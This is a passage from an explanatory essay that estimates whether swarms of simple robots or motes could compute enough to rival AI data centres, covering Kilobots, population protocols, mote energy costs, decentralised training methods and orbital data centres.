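| Better software | 2.5× a year | About 240× | 0.8 |
| All three | 5× a year | About 16,000× | 1.4 |

The figure for better chips may be too high. TSMC says its next generation, due in volume in 2028, will use 25–30% less power at the same speed than the one that entered production in late 2025. Two such steps in six years would only about double the computing per unit of energy. Designers would have to get the remaining factor of four from other changes, such as better layouts or simpler number formats.

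Training compute has grown much faster than fab capacity, partly because AI has taken a growing share of the chips. That share can't keep rising for long. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already made up 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so it would grow by only about half if it replaced every other product. After that, AI's supply of chips could grow only as fast as companies built fabs or improved chips.

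If robots halved the doubling time to one year, fab capacity would grow 64-fold in six years, and that growth would contribute 0.6 of a GPT-sized jump instead of 0.3. That is still less than software would contribute at its recent rate of improvement. Most of the six years would also pass before the robots had any effect, because with today's build and ramp-up times, a fab they started on the first day would take three to five years to reach full production.

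Over longer periods, chip production could catch up, especially if software improvements slowed. Reaching Forethought's ceiling on Earth would take about 18 doublings. That is 36 years at one doubling every two years, or 18 years if robots could double the fabs every year.

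## What can a swarm of simple robots compute?

In theory, a swarm can do any computation that fits in the combined memory of its units, as long as the units can tell one another apart or keep fixed positions. The swarms that people have built do much simpler things, such as forming a shape or recognising one of two symbols. They use small, cheap processors that ordinary chip factories already make, so robots would not have to build new factories before anyone could make a swarm.

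### A thousand Kilobots

Kilobots are research robots 3.3 cm across that stand on stiff legs and slide over a smooth table when their motors vibrate. Each has $14 of parts, an 8 MHz processor and 32 kilobytes of memory (Rubenstein, Ahler and colleagues, 2013, *Kilobot*). Most of that memory holds the program. The robot also has 1 kilobyte for calibration values (Electronic Design, *IR Signals Help Huge Robot “Swarm” Localize, Form Complex Shapes*) and 2 kilobytes of working memory.

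The robots communicate by bouncing infrared light off the table, which reaches neighbours up to 10 cm away. One robot can send up to 30,000 bits a second, but all the robots share a single channel. When 25 robots used it at once, together they sent an average of 240 five-byte messages a second, or fewer than ten each. A robot can also use the signal's brightness to estimate its distance from a neighbour to within about 2 mm. It can't sense the neighbour's direction or measure how far it has itself moved.

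In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard got 1,024 Kilobots to arrange themselves into a starfish and a letter K. Only a few robot swarms had ever exceeded 100 members, according to the Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm*. Every robot ran the same program, which included a picture of the target shape, and four seed robots marked where the shape should start. The program combined three local behaviours:

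- **Gradient formation:** a seed robot transmits the number 0. Every other robot takes the lowest number it receives, adds one and transmits the result. Its number then shows roughly how many robots away the seed is, and by comparing numbers with its neighbours a robot can tell whether it is on the outer edge of the crowd.
- **Edge-following:** a robot on the outer edge moves around the stationary ones, using its distance from them to steer, until it reaches the seed.
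- **Localisation:** a robot calculates its coordinates from its distances to at least three neighbours that already have coordinates.

Suppose a robot is 5 cm from each of three neighbours, at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8) in centimetres. The distances to the first two neighbours leave two possible positions, (3, 4) and (3, −4). Only (3, 4) is also 5 cm from the third. The robot compares this position with the picture and keeps following the edge until it is inside the shape. It stops when it is about to leave the shape or when it reaches a stopped robot with the same gradient number, so the shape fills up in layers.

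Each of the two shapes took about 12 hours. Those runs and 11 smaller experiments all finished without human help, but small errors in position spread to robots that used their neighbours as reference points, which warped the shape, and slow robots caused traffic jams. A robot could not sense that its motor had failed or that another robot had pushed it, but its neighbours could detect this from unexpected changes in their distances to it. The robot could then restart its motors or recalculate its position.

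This took impressive coordination but only modest computation. The swarm didn't choose the shape, and a laptop could have calculated all the final positions almost instantly. The robots used most of their computing to compensate for their poor movement and sensing.

### Majority voting with five units

Population protocols are a theoretical model of what much simpler units could compute. Identical units with a few internal states meet in pairs, and a fixed table specifies how each meeting changes their states. The units have no identities and no control over which other units they meet. The standard example is a flock of birds with a small sensor on each bird.

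*An Introduction to Population Protocols* (Aspnes and Ruppert, 2007) gives a protocol for majority voting. Each unit starts as an active yes (Y) or an active no (N), and may later become a passive yes (y) or a passive no (n).

| Units that meet | Result |
|---|---|
| Y and N | Both become n |
| Y and n | The n becomes y |
| N and y | The y becomes n |
| y and n | The y becomes n |

Opposing active votes cancel in pairs until only the majority side has any left. The remaining active units then convert the passive ones. The last rule ensures that a tie produces the answer "no".

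Suppose units A, B and C start as yes and units D and E as no.

1. A meets D and their votes cancel. The five units are now n, Y, Y, n, N.
2. B meets E and their votes cancel, leaving n, n, Y, n, n.
3. C meets A and converts it, giving y, n, Y, n, n.
4. A meets B and turns back to no, so the units are again n, n, Y, n, n.
5. C meets A, B, D and E in a row, which gives y, y, Y, y, y. No rule applies any more, so the answer is permanent.

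The protocol always reaches the right answer eventually if the meetings are fair, meaning roughly that anything that stays possible happens sooner or later. But setbacks like the one in step 4 can make it very slow. If every pair is equally likely to meet, getting from the end of step 2 to the final answer takes 85 meetings on average. With eleven units and a 6–5 vote, the same stage takes about 6.9 million meetings, because the passive units undo the last active unit's work much more often.

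A faster method gives each unit one of three states: yes, no or blank. When a yes or no unit meets one with the opposite vote, it turns that unit blank, and when it meets a blank unit, it converts it to its own vote. The swarm very probably settles within a number of meetings proportional to n log n, where n is the number of units, but it can get a close vote wrong. A protocol can be both fast and exact if the number of states grows slowly with the size of the swarm.

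Broken units can hide a narrow majority. If five units voting yes fail before interacting with any others, the rest of the swarm can't distinguish a yes lead of five from a tie. Aspnes and Ruppert report that a protocol can be made to tolerate a fixed number of failures, but only for votes that are not too close.

### Why products are out of reach

Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues (2018), in *The Computational Power of Population Protocols*, proved that such units can answer all the yes-or-no questions called semilinear predicates, and no others. These are questions about how many units started with each input, built from comparisons of sums, remainders after division by a fixed number, and the words "and", "or" and "not". For example, the units can determine whether more than 40% of the votes are yes, because this is the same as three times the yes votes exceeding twice the no votes. They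 can also determine whether the number of units is even, but not whether it is prime.

A swarm of such robots also can't determine whether one count is the product of two others. *Mediated Population Protocols* (Michail, Chatzigiannakis and Spirakis, 2010) explains the difficulty. Suppose there are three units of type a and four of type b, and the question is whether there are exactly 12 of type c. The obvious method is to cross off one c for every pair of an a and a b. But when an a meets a b, neither can tell whether they have met before, so they might count the same pair twice. An a with only a few states can't keep a list of the b's it has counted, because there could be any number of them. Majority voting doesn't have this problem, since each active vote cancels only once.

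This explains why the obvious method fails. The proof that every other method fails is more involved. It shows that, past a certain point, one can keep adding suitable batches of units without changing a yes answer, so the inputs that produce a yes follow a regular pattern that products don't fit.

Michail and colleagues solve the problem by adding one bit of memory to the link between each pair of units. When an a and a b have counted each other, they switch their link from 0 to 1 and ignore each other from then on. Two robots that meet by chance have no physical link to store this bit, so they would have to keep the record themselves, which requires a way to identify each other.

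### What memory, identities and fixed positions add

Czerner, Fischer and Guttenberg (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Uniform Population Protocols with Logarithmic Space*, show how a few more states help. In one of their examples, every unit starts with the number 1. When two units with the same number meet, one doubles its number and the other drops to 0. If there are 22 units, three end up with 16, 4 and 2 and the rest with 0, which gives the swarm's size in binary. With 1,024 units, this takes 12 states. Czerner and colleagues report that if the number of states grows more slowly than log n, units that use the same protocol whatever the swarm's size can still compute only semilinear predicates.

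Units in fixed positions meet fewer others than units that mix freely, but they can compute more, even if each has only a few states. Aspnes and Ruppert explain that a line of units can imitate a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each unit stores one square of the tape, and neighbours pass along a marker that shows where the machine is reading. A fixed place in the line works like an identity, which units that mix freely lack because they are interchangeable.

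The table compares these additions by how much memory a conventional computer would need to answer the same questions. It leaves out constant factors, so the last column gives only a rough idea of scale.

| What the units have | Equivalent memory in bits | With 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|
| A few states and free mixing | Semilinear predicates only | – |
| About log n states | (log n)² | 100 |
| A few states and fixed places in a line | n | 1,000 |
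| Identities, and room to store a few others | n log n | 10,000 |
| A little memory on every link | n² | 1 million |

Ten bits are enough to give each of 1,024 robots its own number, and a Kilobot has about 16,000 bits of working memory, so Kilobots could test for products fairly easily. The limit applies to far simpler units, such as reacting molecules or extremely basic sensors.

One-way communication can be a greater handicap. In the weakest version that Angluin and colleagues studied, a unit observes others after a delay, and they don't detect the observation. The unit can learn only whether each input is present somewhere in the swarm, because five identical observations might all be of the same unit. Kilobots also broadcast one-way messages, so a robot could count its neighbours only if each message identified its sender in some way.

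### Cellular automata and amorphous computing

Von Neumann's self-copying pattern ran on a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all update together. His cells had 29 possible states, but two are enough to run any program. In Rule 110, the cells form a single row and each is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or if it and both neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is Turing-universal, which means it can carry out any computation a computer can, given an endless row and the right starting pattern.

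Universality is thus a very weak requirement, and a swarm can meet it without being fast or intelligent. A universal swarm might still take years to do what a phone does in a second. Someone or something would also have to write its program.

Robots in a real swarm are irregularly spaced and update at different times. In the 1990s Harold Abelson, Gerald Sussman and colleagues at MIT began studying how to compute with processors that are randomly placed, share no clock and include some broken ones. They called this amorphous computing, and imagined mixing tiny processors into paint. In simulations, Daniel Coore used gradients to make the processors draw the wiring pattern of an electronic circuit, and Nagpal, who later led the Kilobot project, programmed a sheet of cells to fold itself into shapes. Kilobots use the same kind of gradient.

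Drawing a circuit this way shows that simple local rules can produce a complicated design. But the circuit would be a poor computer, because each wire would be a chain of processors passing messages, and each processor could do more than the transistor at the end of the wire.

### Using robots as a map and as an eye

Around 2001, David Payton and colleagues at HRL Laboratories proposed spreading robots through a building to act as a computing mesh. When one robot finds an injured person, it sends out a message with a counter. Each robot that receives the message adds one to the counter, passes it on, and notes which direction the lowest count came from. A rescuer can then follow those directions from robot to robot to the injured person. If rubble blocks the shortest corridor, no message gets through it, so the lowest counts arrive by another route.

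This is a standard way to find a shortest path, but the robots don't need a map because the building determines which of them can exchange messages. This gives the swarm an advantage over a central computer, which would first have to collect that information.

Swarms can also make choices. Gabriele Valentini and colleagues had 100 Kilobots pick the better of two sites. Robots advertised a site for longer if they had found it good, then updated their preference based on their neighbours' messages. The swarm decided faster but made more mistakes when each robot adopted the majority view among its neighbours than when each copied one neighbour at random.

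Michael Otte of the University of Maryland spread a neural network across a swarm of Kilobots. According to the University of Málaga's *Distributing a neural network among the robots of a swarm*, which summarises the 2018 work, the robots had to learn while running to distinguish patterns in their surroundings, then respond to each with the right group behaviour. A single Kilobot can't see a pattern because it has only one light sensor. Each robot therefore supplied one reading and ran part of the network, and infrared messages connected the parts.

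Maryland Today's *When Robots Put Their Heads Together* describes a test in which the swarm learned to tell a projected peace symbol from a biohazard symbol. The robots then moved to form a picture, and each one's starting position determined whether it became part of, say, an eye or a smile. According to the University of Maryland's *It takes a swarm*, messages sometimes got lost, so Otte made the artificial neurons wait for neighbours that had fallen behind. Waiting keeps the training consistent, but one slow robot can delay the others.

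Otte's experiments used up to 316 robots, enough for an image of about 18 by 18 pixels, and the swarm had to tell two symbols apart. A common beginners' exercise for neural networks uses images of 28 by 28 pixels and has ten handwritten digits to tell apart. The experiments show that a swarm can train and run a neural network without a central computer. They don't suggest that spreading a network across robots gives it any new abilities, apart from sensing and acting in many places at once.

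### Swarms as reservoir computers

In reservoir computing, nobody programs the swarm to compute. Researchers feed a signal into a complicated physical system, record its response, and train only a simple formula that turns the recordings into an answer. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used ripples on water as the reservoir and trained a formula to tell from pictures of the surface whether a spoken word was "zero" or "one".

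In 2021, Thomas Lymburn and colleagues used a simulated flock to predict a predator's movements from the way the flock reacted to them. Tracking individual members worked badly because they were interchangeable and kept changing places. Measuring what the flock was doing at fixed points in space worked better, and the results were best when the flock was on the border between orderly and disorderly movement. Fixed positions made up for the units' lack of identity, as with population protocols.

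In 2024 Xiangzun Wang and Frank Cichos at Leipzig University built a physical reservoir from microscopic swimming particles. It could forecast chaotic signals even though the water constantly jostled the particles. Lasers and a camera steered the particles, so they depended on far more equipment than a free swarm would have. Reservoirs suit tasks that need a short memory of recent inputs. A language model also has to store an enormous number of facts, and a reservoir has no obvious place to put them, because training changes only the formula that converts the reservoir's state into an output.

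### Learning somewhere else

In most recent work on learned swarm control, the learning happens outside the swarm. In 2025 Yuang Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a small neural network in simulation to fly drones around obstacles, then ran it on a $21 computer aboard each drone. Several drones could avoid one another without exchanging messages or following a central plan. A drone flying alone got through unfamiliar, cluttered surroundings 90% of the time.

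The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* contributed more to the learning, but only by supplying data. Neither project needed the robots to pool their processors. For control, training one good model and copying it to every robot is usually easier than splitting the computation among the robots.

### Ant colonies and brains

The hope that a swarm might become intelligent draws heavily on ants and bees. A colony can make a good decision even though no member knows all the options. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt found in 2012 that single *Temnothorax* ants chose worse nests when choosing among eight instead of two, while whole colonies did about equally well with either number. In a colony, each ant has to visit only a few of the nests.

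Groups can also solve problems that their members don't understand. In 2024, Ofer Feinerman's team at the Weizmann Institute had ants and people try to move a T-shaped load through narrow gaps. Larger groups of ants did better than smaller ones, partly because they kept moving in the same direction for longer, which acted as a short-term memory. People did better than ants on average because they could work out the shape of the puzzle. But when the researchers restricted communication, groups of people did worse than individuals.

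Some of these decisions resemble those in brains. Honeybee scouts gather support for rival nest sites until one has enough, and they head-butt scouts dancing for other sites to make them stop. Groups of neurons similarly build up activity for different choices while suppressing one another. In 2019 Ricard Solé, Melanie Moses and Stephanie Forrest distinguished "solid" brains, whose neurons stay in place with lasting connections, from "liquid" brains such as ant colonies, whose members move around and interact briefly.

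The analogy with brains starts to fail at learning, because brains learn mainly by changing the strength of connections. If two robots move apart, anything stored in the connection between them becomes useless, so a liquid brain has to store its memories in its members or in its surroundings, as ants do with scent trails. A neuron also typically has thousands of connections, while a Kilobot in a tightly packed crowd has about 36 others within range, all competing for the same channel.

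Each ant is itself a capable unit, with about 250,000 neurons in its brain by a common estimate, so a colony of 350,000 ants would have roughly as many neurons as a human brain. Some leafcutter colonies have millions of members. They farm fungus and build elaborate nests, but they show no sign of general reasoning. This is fairly strong evidence that general reasoning takes more than a large number of capable units, and that how the units are connected and how evolution or training has shaped those connections matter more.

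A designer could give a swarm lasting connections by keeping the robots still, which a network like Otte's requires while learning. The swarm would then be a solid brain in Solé's sense, but also an ordinary computer network with weak processors and slow links.

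## Could a swarm match a data centre?

No swarm of motes that anyone could build today would come close to matching a data centre. A billion motes would have about as much processing power as one AI chip and would use most of their energy sending messages to each other. Computers scattered around the world can train a language model together over the internet, but each is millions or billions of times faster than a mote.

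### Adding up the processors

If each mote performs a million operations a second, and each operation counts as a FLOP, a billion motes perform 10^15 FLOP per second, or one petaFLOP per second. That is about the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022. At that speed, Grok 4's training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 16,000 years.

A million operations a second is realistic for a very simple robot. *A Two Teraflop Swarm* (Jones, Studley and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a Kilobot performs about 800,000 FLOP per second. The table uses the paper's speeds and prices to calculate how many robots of each kind would provide one petaFLOP per second.

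| Robot | FLOP per second | Robots needed | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilobot | 800,000 | 1.25 billion | £19 billion |
| e-puck | 1.5 million | 670 million | £430 billion |
| Pheeno | 7.2 billion | 140,000 | £28 million |
| Xpuck | 158 billion | 6,300 | £5 million |

Computing power is far cheaper in a few robots with powerful chips than in many robots with weak ones, and an H100 costs only tens of thousands of dollars.

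The calculation also overstates what the motes could do. A Kilobot's processor works only with whole numbers, and Jones and colleagues assume that it needs ten instructions to imitate one operation on decimals. If the motes' million operations were instructions of this kind, the 16,000 years would become 160,000. Solar-powered motes would also stop at night, and motes do no useful work while waiting for messages. If they ran for half of each day and spent nine-tenths of that time waiting, the length of the run would be multiplied by a further 20. Accelerators also run below their peak speeds, but the shortfall is much smaller.

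One accelerator is also a tiny part of a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a leading site, such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, can train models at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second with its chips running at 30% of their peak. Such a site could repeat Grok 4's training in about 19 days. Matching its speed would take 300 trillion motes, which would cost $3 trillion at a penny each and cover 300 square kilometres at a square millimetre each.

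Making so many motes would be a poor use of silicon. The H100's main chip is about 800 square millimetres and performs over a trillion operations a second per square millimetre, while a mote with a square millimetre of chip performs a million. A company with a fab that wanted to add to the world's computing power would do much better to make accelerators.

### What motes can do today

By 2002, researchers on Berkeley's smart dust project had built a solar-powered mote of 16 cubic millimetres, against a goal of one cubic millimetre. It sent its measurements by moving a tiny mirror to change how it reflected a laser beam from a base station. The mote used very little energy because the base station supplied the light, but this also meant that motes could not exchange results directly.

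David Blaauw, Dennis Sylvester and colleagues at the University of Michigan later built complete computers at the millimetre scale. A photograph from Michigan Engineering (2025) shows one of these, the Michigan Micro Mote, in close-up above part of a US penny. In 2018 the group made a temperature sensor, 0.3 mm on each side, that contained a processor. It lost its program whenever the power went off, and the researchers said it was a matter of opinion whether to call it a computer.

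The same group supplied the computer for the microrobots introduced in *Microscopic robots that sense, think, act, and compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) gives their size as about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, smaller than a grain of salt. They swim, sense their surroundings, cost a penny each and can run for months. Pulses of light power and program them. According to Electronics360, each has its own address, so researchers can give different robots different programs.

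These robots are remarkable sensors, but they would make a very weak computer. Blaauw says that each robot's solar cells produce about 75 nanowatts. A billion robots would fit in a three-litre jug and cost about $10 million, and together they would produce about 75 watts, roughly a tenth of what one H100 uses. To report a temperature, a robot wiggles in a coded pattern, which a researcher reads through a microscope with a camera. This works for an occasional measurement, but running a language model across the swarm would require vastly faster connections between robots.

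### The two-teraflop swarm

Jones and colleagues took the opposite approach and built a small swarm of computationally powerful robots. They added a single-board computer, with the kind of chip found in phones, to each of 16 e-pucks, which are wheeled robots about 7 cm across. In theory, each of the resulting robots, called Xpucks, can perform 158 billion FLOP per second, and all 16 together can perform 2.5 trillion.

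The measured speeds were much lower. The researchers had the chip multiply large matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the work in training a language model. Its graphics processor reached 17.7 billion FLOP per second out of a theoretical 122 billion, and its ordinary processors reached 9.1 billion out of about 36 billion. The chip was idle most of the time while numbers arrived from its own memory. If both kinds of processor could sustain these speeds at once, the "two-teraflop" swarm would reach about 0.43 teraflops.

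Battery life is another limit. An Xpuck ran for almost three hours on light work, such as processing camera images. Multiplying matrices on the graphics processor drew about 8 watts, which would empty the battery in under an hour and a half.

The researchers used the swarm to evolve programs for controlling the robots. In a typical run, a robot might keep 50 candidate programs, test each from 10 starting positions and repeat this for 100 generations, which takes 50,000 simulations. Each Xpuck could simulate its own candidates and occasionally swap good ones with other robots. A swarm is well suited to this because the robots hardly need to communicate. Training a language model is much harder to divide up, since each part of the model has to adapt to the other parts.

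### Where would the model go?

A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A mote with a Kilobot's 2 kilobytes of working memory could hold 1,024 parameters, so just storing the model would fill about 100 million motes. Training usually takes about eight times as much memory, because the computer also has to track how it is adjusting each parameter. That would fill about 800 million motes, so a swarm of a billion could hold only one copy.

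Dividing a model so finely also creates a lot of traffic. Most of a language model's work is multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of parameters. Suppose each mote holds a block of 32 rows and 32 columns. For every token, it has to:

1. receive 32 numbers from other motes
2. perform 1,024 multiplications and about as many additions
3. send 32 results

That is about 2,048 operations for 64 numbers exchanged, or 32 operations per number. In general, a block with k rows and k columns takes about 2k² operations and exchanges 2k numbers, so the ratio is k. An accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold a block 200,000 numbers wide and perform 200,000 operations for each number exchanged. Real models consist of many smaller matrices, which lowers the accelerator's ratio, but it would still be in the thousands.

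Epoch AI uses the same relationship to explain why large models are easier to split between distant computers than small ones. Computation grows with the square of a model's width, while communication grows only in proportion to the width. Splitting work among motes has the opposite effect, because the smaller each mote's piece is, the larger the share of its time it spends communicating.

### What a message costs

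A common radio chip in sensor motes of the 2000s sent 250,000 bits a second and used about 50 milliwatts, or 0.2 microjoules per bit. Sending a 16-bit number therefore took 3.2 microjoules, and receiving it took about the same. An Xpuck's graphics processor could perform about 7,000 operations with the energy needed to send one number. The mote in the example performs only 32 operations per number, so it would use over 200 times as much energy on its radio as on its calculations.

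To produce one token with the whole model, 100 million motes would each exchange 64 numbers. That takes 10^8 × 64 × 3.2 microjoules, or about 20,000 joules. An answer of 100 tokens would use over half a kilowatt-hour, enough to run a refrigerator for about half a day. At an H100's peak efficiency, the calculations for one token take less than a fifth of a joule. Real data centres use more than that, but far less than 20,000 joules.

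Better processors would not solve this problem. In full sunlight, a square millimetre of solar cell might supply 0.2 milliwatts. If a mote's processor were as efficient as an H100, it could use that power to perform nearly 300 million operations a second, far more than the million assumed so far. But with the same power, the radio could send only 1,000 bits a second, or about 60 numbers.

Communication takes much less energy over short distances. Motes a few millimetres apart could use weaker signals, and motes that touched could use wires. In an accelerator, the processors are about as close together as they can be. An H100 has nearly 17,000 simple processing cores on one piece of silicon, and the wires between them carry data for a tiny fraction of the energy a radio would use. Moving motes closer and closer together to save energy would eventually produce something much like an ordinary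 chip.

### Training by radio

The usual way to share training among many computers is data parallelism. Each computer has its own copy of the model and works on different examples. After every batch, the computers average the changes they have calculated for the model, so that all the copies stay identical.

Epoch AI calculates how long the communication would take if a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, were trained over home internet connections. At 32 bits per parameter, each computer must send and receive 2 × 671 billion × 32, or 4.3 × 10^13, bits for every update. At an upload speed of 60 million bits a second, that takes about 8 days. Training takes 235,000 updates, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

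The motes' radio is 240 times slower. One update would take more than five years, and the whole run about 1.3 million years. These figures assume that each unit has its own radio channel and room for the entire model, although a mote could hold less than a millionth of one per cent of it.

Researchers have found ways to reduce this traffic. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each group of computers trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before the groups combine their changes. If a parameter starts at 1.00 and three groups change it to 1.10, 1.16 and 1.04, the average change is +0.10, so in the simplest version all three continue from 1.10. DiLoCo also takes earlier changes into account, which improves the result. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

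The messages can also be much shorter. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) split the list of changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each computer stores what it left out and adds it to later changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

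They also share changes only once every 30 steps, which brings the total saving to about 4,400-fold. Over the motes' radio, that would cut the time from 1.3 million years to about 290 years.

### Training over the internet

These methods work well over ordinary internet connections. Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers that could join or leave at any time. The model scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on a broad test of knowledge and slightly lower on most of the common-sense tests. Llama 2 70B was released in 2023 and trained in a conventional data centre. Training the new model took roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the total for Grok 4.

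Lidin and colleagues describe their run as the largest of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, disputes this in a press release, saying that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over one-gigabit-per-second connections. The press release compares the models by size rather than by how much computing went into them.

Neither project is much like a swarm of motes. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, which together have a higher peak speed than ten billion motes.

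The closest thing to a swarm of weak computers is the network that trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Volunteers contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. The researchers divided the model into seven stages, and each machine held only one. Every small batch of text passed through a machine at each stage in turn, and the software sent more work to faster machines and avoided those that had failed.

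Avraham and colleagues had to reduce two kinds of traffic:

- Between stages, a batch of 4,096 tokens produced 671 million bits, which would take over three seconds to send at the required internet speed of 200 million bits a second. They designed the model so that a message about a hundredth of that size contained the same information.
- Machines at the same stage had to keep their copies similar. Averaging one layer in full would have meant sending about 10 billion bits, so the machines averaged a random 5% of the parameters at a time, in the background.

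The run was 63% as efficient as H100s in a data centre, even though computers left 607 times. This is strong evidence that a changing collection of ordinary computers can train a useful language model. But the run depended on a stable core of the company's own machines, which ran all of the first and last stages and part of every other stage.

The run was also small. It used 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, an average of about 9 × 10^15 per second. At that speed, training Grok 4 would take nearly 1,800 years. Yet each machine contributed on the order of ten trillion FLOP per second, ten million times as much as a mote, and its connection was 800 times as fast as the motes' radio.

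### More units, more failures

If each of a billion motes failed once a year on average, about 32 would fail every second. Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google studied a milder version of this problem in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), simulating 1.2 million chips with one failing about every 26 seconds. Conventional training, in which a failure interrupts every chip, did useful work only 58% of the time, even when it could continue on the remaining chips. Dividing the chips into eight groups that didn't wait for one another raised this to 88%. Models trained this way were about as good as conventionally trained ones, at sizes of up to 9 billion parameters.

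The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used thousands of chips rather than a million. As a rule of thumb, the researchers also suggest that the number of chips in each group is what matters. In their simulation, reaching 88% requires groups of about 150,000 chips, so a billion motes would have to form nearly 7,000 groups. Each group needs its own copy of the model, but a billion motes have only enough memory for one. The swarm could not use this method without far more memory in each mote or a far smaller model.

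Training also becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI reports that with DiLoCo, eight groups need 1.5 times as much computing as one to reach the same result. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need 6 times as much computing as one, and a billion would need almost 60 times as much. Nobody has tested anything near a billion groups, so the last figure is only a rough indication.

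The outlook is much better for powerful computers. Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to limit training over the internet any time soon, because developers have so far combined only a few of the available methods for working around them. It thinks finding enough computers will be harder. The largest project of this kind was Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins and peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, it could provide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI expects such networks to keep growing quickly but not to catch up with the largest training runs this decade.

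AI companies may also spread training over long distances, mainly to find enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would be one of the largest data centres in the world. Even inside a data centre, moving data can limit training. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this starts at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, only 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

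### Utility fog and computing with molecules

Much better motes might match a data centre, though today's can't. In J. Storrs Hall's utility fog, each robot would be a tenth of a millimetre across, so a cubic metre would hold about a trillion. At a million operations a second each, they would match 1,000 H100s. They would hold on to one another with tiny arms and pass power and messages through their grips, which would avoid the energy use of radio.

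Heat would limit the fog's speed, though. If the fog were as efficient as an H100, a cubic metre at full speed would give off 700 kilowatts, as much as a few hundred electric kettles. Hall wanted people to be able to live inside the fog, so it could run at only a tiny fraction of that speed. Nobody has built one of the fog's robots. The Penn and Michigan microrobots are only two or three times as wide as Hall's design, but they have no arms and can't pass power to one another.

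Molecules, which are smaller still, can also compute. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA to find a route that visited each of seven cities once. Some strands stood for cities and others for the roads between them, and they joined up in a test tube to form vast numbers of possible routes at the same time. Adleman then spent about a week in the laboratory picking out the right one. He estimated that the reactions could perform 2 × 10^19 operations per joule, which is over ten million times as many as an H100 performs.

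However, trying every route requires enough DNA to represent them all. Juris Hartmanis, another computer scientist, calculated that the same method with 200 cities would need DNA weighing more than the Earth. DNA can also form neural networks, but they are slow. Caltech researchers made one in 2011 that had four artificial neurons and took about eight hours to give an answer. DNA computing could be useful inside cells, where ordinary chips can't go, but there is little reason to expect it to train large models.

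Physics would allow enormously better motes than today's. Landauer's limit for erasing one bit is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, E is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. If a FLOP erases about ten bits, as in Forethought's estimate, a microrobot with 75 nanowatts could perform about 2.6 trillion FLOP per second. A robot smaller than a grain of salt would then be slightly faster than all 16 Xpucks together are on paper.

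More efficient chips would make a swarm more capable, but they would not help it catch up, because a data centre could use the same technology. A 700-watt accelerator has over nine billion times as much power as one of the microrobots, and it would keep that advantage if both reached Landauer's limit.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI chips on large groups of satellites in orbits where sunlight is almost constant. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. Its example design has 81 satellites that carry Google's AI chips, fly within a kilometre of a central point and communicate by laser. In a laboratory test, the laser link carried 800 billion bits a second in each direction, about three million times the rate of the motes' radio. Google planned to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027.

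In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The proposed satellites would have 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, enough for roughly 100 accelerators, so a one-tonne satellite would be as fast as 100 billion motes. Such an application reserves the right to launch but doesn't show that the company can build the satellites.

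Some of the technology already works on a small scale. In late 2025 the start-up Starcloud ran an H100 in orbit and used it to train a very small language model. Larger satellites would have more trouble with heat, which they can lose only by radiating it away. At 60°C, a panel that radiates from both sides sheds about 1.25 kilowatts per square metre, so 100 kilowatts would require about 80 square metres of panel, and more if the panel also absorbed sunlight.

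Google estimated that orbital data centres might compete with those on the ground if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which it thought could happen by the mid-2030s. Launching a one-tonne satellite would then cost about $200,000, much less than the accelerators on board. Technicians still couldn't easily replace a failed chip in orbit.

Orbital data centres could add to the supply of computing if launches became cheap enough. Each satellite would be a small data centre, however, so they would not make large numbers of weak units any more useful.

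## What would follow for safety and the distribution of power?

Factories that grew without human labour could make most goods much cheaper. They could also give the first country to build them a large military advantage, and both governments and AI systems would need people less. Swarms matter less here, since motes don't copy themselves and compute very little. But the first safeguards people proposed were for tiny machines that do copy themselves, and some of those safeguards would also suit factories.

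### What people hope to gain

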